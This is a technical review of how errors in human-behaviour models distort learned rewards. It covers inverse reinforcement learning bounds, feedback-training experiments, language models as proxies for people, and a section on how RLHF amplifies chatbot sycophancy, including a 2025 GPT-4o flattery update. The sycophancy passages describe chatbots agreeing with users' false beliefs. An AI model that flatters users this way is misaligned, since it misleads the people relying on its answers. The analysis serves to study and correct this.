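| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no assumption of near-optimality | 72.4% | 2.6% |
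| Learned planner, starting from an optimal one | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The best predictor produced almost worthless rewards. Nothing in the first method ties the numbers in the reward function to their usual meaning, so the network can learn to give them a different one. The network then predicts well with these rewards, but they are useless to a robot that plans normally. The exact planner's accuracy is low partly because several actions are often equally good.

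Recent successors have more data but do not solve this problem. Centaur learned from real people, but it predicts their choices without separating what they want from how they decide. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both, but for language models rather than people. The researchers fitted the model to answers to direct questions, then used it to predict choices in the final round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The language models kept more money for themselves than predicted. A model fitted in one setting may therefore fail in another, which casts doubt on the assumption that a decision-maker behaves the same way across tasks.

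### Changing how people give feedback

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's behavior fit the model. In five experiments with 241 participants, they taught everyone the reward function of a grid game and asked them to compare short clips. They then tested three interventions.

The first experiment displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. The second used practice questions and feedback to teach people to calculate one of these scores. A follow-up trained people on the delivery game and tested them on a space game with different rewards. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). A follow-up added tunnels with random exits and a question aimed at the change in expected return, "Which path do you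 prefer to start with?"

The table shows how often people's choices matched those given by applying the target score without error, and whether rewards learned from their choices led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices.

| Intervention | Target | People (changed / control) | Match in control group | Match after change | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
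| Scores displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Scores displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
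| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| New question, random exits | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| New question, random exits | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

All four gains for partial return and the first two for regret were statistically significant. The other four changes were not. Regret training may have failed to carry over to the new game because it was tiring. People in that group found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return, and they rated themselves worse at working out the score. The question about where people would prefer to start moved judgments significantly toward regret, which was not its target.

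A closer fit between people's judgments and the preference model did not guarantee a better learned reward. People trained on partial return followed the rule well, yet the rewards learned from their choices were poor. Too few clips ended early for the data to determine the constant in the reward. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with early endings improved the results considerably. In the new game, regret training improved the learned rewards without changing how well judgments fit regret, so something other than conformity to the model must have caused the improvement.

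The evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Outside the first experiment, each group had nine or ten people, and the tests treat each person's roughly 50 judgments as independent. The researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test. In the training experiment, they also removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

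A milder intervention directs people's attention. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot identifies which features its demonstrations covered poorly, then shows a person two paths that differ in those features and asks the person to focus on them. The likelihood gives the named features a positive β and all others a β of zero. In a user study, both the choice of questions and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward. However, the likelihood is wrong if the person ignores the request. Suppose the robot asks about distance to a bystander, and the person rejects the path farther from the bystander because it passes over a hot stove. The system will infer that the person wants the robot closer to the bystander.

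### Measuring values or replacing them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express a reward function but not the function itself. Their study could not test whether this holds for people's own values, because it assigned values to participants. Outside the laboratory, whether an intervention leaves people's values unchanged depends on the intervention.

Displaying scores requires a reward function in advance. If a designer guessed that function, people who followed the display would repeat the guess in their answers, and the system would count those answers as evidence and infer the designer's guess instead of their values. Training people to add up what happened in a clip, or to judge the decisions in it, can still leave them free to decide what counts as good. When it does, the training works like a clearer survey question, and the system learns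 more from each answer.

A trained answer may not be what the person prefers. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), people taught partial return gave an average rating of 4.2 for how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better. People taught the regret rule gave an average of 6.3. Trained answers can still help a system infer a reward, but a developer shouldn't describe them as preferences. Ordinary feedback can be influenced too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their judgments when they believed they were training an AI.

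A designer can check for replacement by training one system on feedback from instructed judges and another on ordinary feedback. The designer then asks new people, who never learned the rule, which system behaves better. If they prefer the second system's behavior, the instructions probably removed something people care about.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

When human data are scarce, a designer may ask a language model to predict what people would do, or to play the participants. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions on 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Without step-by-step reasoning, the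 models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

The same study asked models to infer preferences from choices. The models ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular candy, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally. A human reviewer can therefore find a language model's interpretation of someone's behavior sensible because both make the same mistake.

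More recent models often choose even more rationally themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found this in models that reason before answering, across model families and sizes. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a sure amount 99.2 percent of the time when the gamble was worth more on average, and 2.6 percent of the time when it was worth less. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models became more human-like in tasks about preferences, though they often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

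A model could choose rationally and still predict people well, so tests of its predictions matter more than tests of its own choices. Binz and colleagues used records from 208,021 participants to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the assistants developers make by post-training them. Post-training made predictions of people worse in every model family they tested. The average effect was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly improved its predictions of that person.

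Whether a base or post-trained model predicts people better also depends on the type of task. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained one in 22. In single-round games and lotteries, the post-trained models won more often. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to predict behavior that people approve of, which works until players start to bluff and retaliate. *SimBench* (2025) found a similar split: instruction training improved predictions on questions where people agree and worsened them where people don't.

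A model may predict people's choices correctly but be wrong about what causes them. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between standard and premium products. Describing a purchase as a treat made every model choose premium more often, as it does with people. According to the theory they tested, this happens because the description makes people care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where they could measure this, only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. This is a serious fault for value inference, because the system is trying to learn the weights people place on price and quality.

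The 2024 finding therefore still partly holds. Reasoning models remain more rational than people in many tasks, and post-training often makes predictions of people worse, though not in every task. None of these later studies repeats Liu and colleagues' prediction test on the strongest models of late 2026, so a designer who wants to use one of those models should first test it on held-out human choices.

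Testing a likelihood on simulated participants is riskier still, because they may not make the errors that the likelihood has to handle. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) found that neither language models nor specialized decision models reproduced the inattention people show when choosing between jobs. If a simulated participant takes the better of two options 98 percent of the time and real people take it 75 percent of the time, a β fitted to the simulation will be about three and a half times too high.

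## Estimating how likelihood errors reach the learned objective

A wrong likelihood changes the reward that a system infers, and a machine then optimizes that reward. The error can shrink or grow at either step.

The person in the living room loses 1 point for each rug square and, at β = 1, takes the detour 73 percent of the time. Suppose that on some walks they go straight across out of habit, and the likelihood leaves habit out. The system infers a penalty of x points per square from the share of detours, by setting the log odds of a detour equal to 2x − 1. A robot then uses this penalty in the same room and in a hall where a shortcut saves 3 points but crosses four rug squares.

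| Walks made out of habit | Share of detours | Inferred penalty | Robot in the living room | Robot in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1.00 | Goes around | Goes around |
| 20% | 58% | 0.67 | Goes around | Crosses, losing 1 point |
| 40% | 44% | 0.38 | Crosses, losing 1 point | Crosses, losing 1 point |

In the second row, the error causes harm only outside the setting where the system learned the reward. A designer therefore needs to know both how much a likelihood error can change the learned reward and where the system will use that reward.

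### A tiny model error with a huge effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied the first of these questions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the likelihood by its divergence from the person's behavior, which is the log of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one, averaged over the person's actions. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They do not try to bound performance loss, because in some environments even a small difference between two rewards can lead to a large difference in performance.

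Their first result is that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every observed action is the one with the highest probability density for that person.

In the paper's example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The parameter θ is near 0 if they like low numbers and near 1 if they like high ones. The system sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. θ is actually near 0, but the person is a billion times more drawn to a very narrow band at the top of the scale than the model assumes. If the band is a trillionth of the scale wide, the person chooses a number in it only about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.01.

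Hong and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely in practice. The person's quirk would have to affect exactly the observed actions, and those actions are not typical of that person.

### When the error stays in proportion

Under a further assumption, called strong log-concavity, they derive a reassuring bound:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × divergence

This argument assumes that the log of each action's probability curves downward as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. With unlimited data, the true reward fits worse under the assumed model than the best-fitting reward does, but by no more than the divergence. Because of this curvature, the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best-fitting reward. The squared distance between the true reward and the best-fitting one is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

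The assumption fails if raising a parameter makes an action less likely and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

Even when the assumption holds, c may be very small. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the first. If the two options' values can differ by up to 5 points, c is 0.0066, and a divergence of 0.01 guarantees only that the squared error is below about 3.

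A small c means that behavior barely responds to some part of the reward. Suppose a shortcut saves a driver one minute but adds a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, and the driver takes it half the time. A crash must then be as bad to the driver as losing a million minutes. If the system's model puts the added risk at two in a million, an error of only one in a million, the system will infer half a million minutes, which is half the true value.

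### Putting numbers into the discounting bound

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular faults can cause. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the system assumes γ, then

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × |γ − γ*| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ*)]

With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.85, this gives

2 × 4 × 1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.15) = 26.7

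A divergence of 26.7 would mean that the model typically gives the person's actions about one 400-billionth of their true probability. A model that guesses at random among four actions has a divergence of at most 1.39, so the bound is almost useless here. It also limits only the divergence, and a designer still has to multiply it by 2/c to limit the reward error.

A direct calculation is more useful. Suppose a person with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.85 chooses between half a point now and 1 point in five steps. They wait 48.6 percent of the time, whereas a model with a discount factor of 0.9 predicts 52.3 percent. The divergence is 0.003, while the bound for two actions is 13.3. If the system uses 0.9 to infer the size of the later reward, it gets 0.75 points instead of 1. The error grows with the delay, because each step multiplies the estimate by 0.85/0.9. For a reward 50 steps away,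 it would infer only 6 percent of the true value.

### Grids and Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues looked for the sudden jumps that the first result allows. They began with three grids in which a simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1 point. The system had to infer the goal's value, which was 3 points. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others discounted the future too steeply. As the researchers made each fault worse, the reward error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

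They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's position. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed or had not finished learning the game.

For the last test, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten people's flights and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the system a series of models that mixed this policy with near-perfect play in varying proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the human policy's share of the model grew.

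This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the system had to infer only a single number, and each better model contained more of the policy that had produced the data. In practice, a designer who improves a likelihood may remove one error that had been offsetting another. The test also provides little evidence about differences between the ten players, since one network imitated them all.

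### Which planners tolerate which errors

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They call a likelihood robust to an error if every reward the system could infer, given unlimited data, is close to the true one. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy planners, they prove that the likelihood is robust if the person behaves as the assumed planner would with a slightly different reward, and that under any other error the inferred reward can be far from the true one.

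The table combines this work with results from their 2023 paper on misspecification. It assumes unlimited demonstrations in one environment.

| Error in the likelihood | Optimal planner | Boltzmann-rational planner | Maximum causal entropy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong β or α | Does not apply | Tolerates any error | Tolerates any error |
| Wrong pattern of mistakes, though the best action is still the most common | Not robust | Still finds the best actions | Finds them only if the behavior fits some reward with the same best actions |
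| Slightly wrong discount factor | Not robust | Not robust | Not robust |
| Slightly wrong transition probabilities | Not robust | Not robust | Not robust |
| Any small change in behavior | Not robust | Not robust | Not robust |

The first row is consistent with the earlier warnings about overestimating β because it assumes unlimited data from a single source and no prior, and under those conditions a wrong β only rescales the reward. The second row covers, for example, a person who takes the best action 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random, regardless of the stakes. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality will get the sizes of this person's preferences wrong but will still identify the best actions. The optimal planner is not robust to any error because many different rewards share the same best actions, so the reward remains uncertain even when the planner describes the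 person correctly.

### Why a slightly wrong discount factor can matter so much

The result for the discount factor comes from potential shaping, and it holds however close the assumed value is to the true one, as long as actions affect what happens next. If the garden in the earlier example had a potential of 10,000 instead of 10, a round trip there would still add nothing for a person with a discount factor of 0.9, so the shaping would not change what they do.

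At a discount factor of 0.89, the loss on the way back counts for 100 points less, so the round trip gains 100 points. With a potential of −10,000, it would lose 100. The person behaves the same way with either potential, so a system that assumes 0.89 infers the same reward in both cases. But at 0.89 the two true rewards favor nearly opposite behavior, so the inferred reward cannot be close to both.

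Errors about the transition probabilities have a similar effect. A person who thinks a slippery path is an even gamble between winning and losing 1,000 points will value it at zero points. If the system puts the chance of winning at 51 percent, the path is worth 20 points on average.

Both arguments depend on rewards with huge parts that almost cancel. A designer can exclude such rewards by limiting the size of the reward or the features it depends on, and Skalse and Abate agree that this might help. But the limits must not exclude the person's real values. For example, the driver may see a crash as an enormous loss, even though that loss has little effect on expected reward because a crash is so unlikely.

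### Two ways to measure a wrong reward

The two groups also disagree about what counts as a large error. Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance, which ignores differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies. To compute it, they remove potential shaping from each reward, along with any shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes, and scale what remains to a length of one. The STARC distance is half the distance between the two results. It is zero if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and one if the rankings are opposite.

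Suppose the reward consists only of how many points better tea is than coffee.

| Tea's advantage under two rewards | Squared distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and −0.001 | 0.000004 | 1 |
| 1 and 100 | 9,801 | 0 |

The first row explains the result on small changes in behavior. At β = 1, the first person picks tea 50.025 percent of the time and the second 49.975 percent, so a very slight change in behavior is enough to make one look like the other. Mistaking one for the other is the largest possible error under the STARC distance but almost no error under Hong and colleagues' measure.

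For a machine that serves one person a drink, the second view seems right, because the mistake loses about a thousandth of a point. That view is less convincing if the machine makes the same choice for millions of people. The designer may also have misjudged the person's β. Someone who picks almost at random may hardly care, or may care a lot but find the options hard to tell apart.

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which rules out potential shaping. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. But their own guarantee has to cover every reward in the allowed set, however implausible, and they suggest that a more probabilistic definition might give milder results. The two conclusions are therefore compatible, since a better likelihood will usually give a better reward when a few well-chosen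 parameters describe what a person might want, but even a good likelihood guarantees very little when the reward can be almost anything.

### Mistaking advantages for rewards

A likelihood for comparisons can be wrong about what judges compare and still lead to good behavior. Knox and colleagues (2023) analyze the case where judges compare regret but the system assumes they compare partial return. The score the system learns for each step is then actually the optimal advantage, which is the negative of that step's regret. The best action in a state scores zero, and any other action scores less.

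If the system learns the advantage exactly, using it as the reward leaves the best behavior unchanged, whatever the discount factor. The advantage is never above zero, so no plan can total more than zero, and a plan reaches zero only by taking the best action at every step. The system may even learn faster, because the advantage already reflects each action's long-term consequences. In simulations, Knox and colleagues found that a standard learning method needed less experience when trained on the advantage than on the true reward.

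Errors in the learned score can make an agent loop instead of finishing its task. As in the delivery study, comparisons of equally long segments don't determine a constant added to every score, so the data don't fix the best action's score at zero. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move. A move toward the destination has an advantage of 0, and a move away has an advantage of −2 because the van must also come back, so driving away and back totals −2. If the learned scores are all too high by 0.5, the loop totals −1 and the van still delivers. If they are all too high by 1.5, the loop totals +1 and the van drives back and forth forever.

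Knox and colleagues predicted that the machine would never finish if any loop had a positive total under the learned score, and that it would finish even when it should carry on if every loop had a negative total. They ran 1,080 simulations on 90 small grids, comparing maximizing the total score with taking the highest-scoring action at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of these went as predicted. In the other two runs, both methods did almost perfectly.

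Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, but it is the right method only if judges compare regret. A designer who isn't sure they do can again include segments that end early and count every step after the end as zero. In the simulations, this moved the best action's score closer to zero, but not all the way.

### Errors in what the system believes

A system may also misjudge the situation a comparison was about. Suppose that 73 percent of the time, people prefer an answer that explains a technical term, and that the explanation helps only beginners. The log odds are 1, so at β = 1 the explanation is worth 1 point on average. If half the users are beginners, it is worth 2 points to a beginner. If the system's estimate is 80 percent beginners, it will infer only 1.25 points, and more comparisons will increase its confidence in that figure rather than correct it.

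Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound this kind of error. Their system never sees the true state of the world. It keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these beliefs with a model that it has learned from data. The bound on the reward error is a sum of three terms:

- a sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons
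- an error from the system's mistaken beliefs
- an error from the regularization that keeps the estimate stable.

With the regularization they recommend, the last two terms together shrink with the square root of the belief error, so to halve them the designer must cut the belief error to a quarter. Collecting more comparisons does not directly reduce either term.

For the bound to apply, mistakes in the beliefs must fade instead of building up. Zolnouri and Cayci require

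α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the current states differ, and κ_Φ does the same for observations. Both run from 0 to 1. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5, and the average belief error is at most twice the error that the faulty model adds in one step. If different states always lead to different next states, κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1, so the average belief error has no guaranteed bound.

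The bound is also very loose for long clips, because it divides by a number ρ that shrinks exponentially with clip length. For ten steps, with features and weights no larger than 1, ρ is about two in a billion. The bound is more useful for identifying which errors more data can fix than for estimating their size. It covers only errors in the system's beliefs, and it assumes that the judges have correct beliefs and answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. It therefore doesn't apply to judges who misread what they see, like the one who wrongly thought that the treasure map wrapped around.

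### How preference training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from annotators' choices through the reward to the chatbot's behavior. They start with the last step. In an idealized form of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer according to

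new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

where k measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained chatbot agrees 20 percent of the time. If agreeing answers earn 1 point more than correcting ones, the share of agreement rises to 40 percent at k = 1 and 83 percent at k = 3. If the chatbot had never agreed in the first place, training would have had nothing to amplify.

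When rewards vary within each group, agreement increases if and only if the average of exp(k × reward) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. For small k, this usually means that agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. For larger k, a few high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing answers have the lower average. Suppose the chatbot agrees half the time, and every correcting answer earns 1 point. One agreeing answer in ten earns 5 points and the rest earn nothing, so agreeing answers average only 0.5. With light training (k = 0.1), agreement falls slightly, to 49 percent. With stronger training (k = 1), it rises to 85 percent, because the exponential gives the rare 5-point answers much more weight. A developer who tested only light training would wrongly expect stronger training to reduce agreement too.

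If the Bradley–Terry model fits, annotators' choices produce a higher average reward for agreement exactly when the log odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one are positive on average. A majority for agreement does not guarantee this. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat correcting answers 60 percent of the time, and the tenth loses 99 percent of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54 percent of comparisons, but the average log odds are −0.09, so correcting answers get the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that correcting answers can get the higher average reward however large the majority for agreement is.

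They then measured how common the problem is. For each of several thousand prompts in which a user suggested an answer or questioned the chatbot's answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

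To test the prediction about training, the researchers had another chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others. Some of the measured gap may come from style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, and the agreeing ones may have sounded more encouraging.

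They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers. In the example with a gap of 1 point, the penalty is 1 point. They do not test this correction, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A chatbot trained against a flawed detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### GPT-4o and short-term approval

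The best-known case is a 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed this to post-training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals.

A thumbs-up click shows that the user liked an answer at that moment, before they could find out whether it was right. The user also wrote the prompt, so they share any mistake it contains. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that judgments from the people who wrote the prompts make a chatbot more sycophantic than judgments from other people would, but they have not tested this.

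A small change in the weight of such a signal can reverse the effect of training. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for correction than for agreement, while a reward based on clicks is 3 points higher for agreement. If clicks get a weight of w and the main reward gets the rest, the combined reward is 4w − 1 points higher for agreement than for correction, so training favors agreement once w exceeds 0.25. With k = 3 and an initial agreement rate of 20 percent, training lowers the rate to 12 percent at w = 0.2 and raises it to 31 percent at w = 0.3.

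### Separating the likelihood from the data and the optimizer

Sycophancy can have several causes with different remedies. The likelihood may describe how people choose incorrectly, the data may come from the wrong judges or questions, or training may exploit mistakes in the reward that would never show up in ordinary answers.

Shapira and colleagues give an example of four answers whose pairwise preferences no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce. The average log odds favor agreement over correction by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward scores agreement 0.07 points below correction. Both calculations use the same choices, so the reversal comes entirely from the Bradley–Terry likelihood, which requires a single score for each answer.

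Annotators' fondness for agreement is harder to classify. Shapira and colleagues treat it as a property of the preferences, which the reward model has learned correctly. For value inference, one can also call it a missing term in the likelihood, like the bias in surveys about spending:

P(correcting answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β gap − b]))

Suppose annotators choose the correct answer 88 percent of the time when the user has expressed no opinion, and 60 percent of the time when the user has stated a false belief. At β = 1, the reward gap between the correct and incorrect answers is 2 points without a stated opinion, and b, the amount by which the false belief shrinks that gap, is 1.6. This estimate of b is valid only if the user's opinion doesn't change how valuable the two answers are. The designer can then remove b from the reward, or collect labels from people who check the facts first.

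| Source of the error | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Another plausible likelihood, fitted to the same data, gives a different reward | Change the model or collect data that can tell the two apart |
| Biased data | Judges prefer answers that an independent check finds to be worse | Use other judges, or give them more time and information |
| Over-optimization | The learned reward keeps rising with more training, but new ratings from the same kind of judges start to fall | Train less, or collect ratings of the new answers |

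The third test can also rule out some sources of error. If the judges like flattery, their ratings will keep rising with the learned reward, and only an independent check will reveal the problem.

### A sensitivity check

Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest a check that a designer can run before relying on a learned reward.

1. List the likelihoods that remain plausible after testing on held-out behavior. Include different choice sets, discount factors and values of β, and any bias that the tests revealed.
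2. Simulate people who follow each alternative with a known reward. Increase each fault gradually from zero, infer the reward with the standard likelihood, and record both the reward error and the performance loss. A sudden jump in either marks a fault that needs closer study.
3. Fit every likelihood on the list to the real data. Where there is enough data, also train a network to imitate people, and mix its predictions with those of a model of near-perfect behavior in different proportions, as Hong and colleagues did.
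4. Find the best plan under each inferred reward, then score that plan under all the other rewards. Do this in every environment where the machine will work, because a reward error may have no effect in the one that supplied the data.
5. For a system trained on comparisons, repeat the fourth step with weak and strong optimization.

Suppose the person in the living room takes the detour on 58 percent of walks. A likelihood without habit gives a rug penalty of 0.67, and one in which 20 percent of walks are habitual gives a penalty of 1. Both likelihoods fit the data perfectly. The designer then scores the two plans for the hall.

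| Plan in the hall | Net gain if the penalty is 0.67 | Net gain if the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug | +0.3 | −1 |
| Go around | 0 | 0 |

Crossing gains 0.3 points if the first likelihood is right and loses 1 point if the second is. Unless the designer has good reason to think habit plays no part, the robot should go around. Observing more walks of the same kind would not show which likelihood is right, but the designer could remind the person about the rug before a few walks and see whether they take the detour more often.
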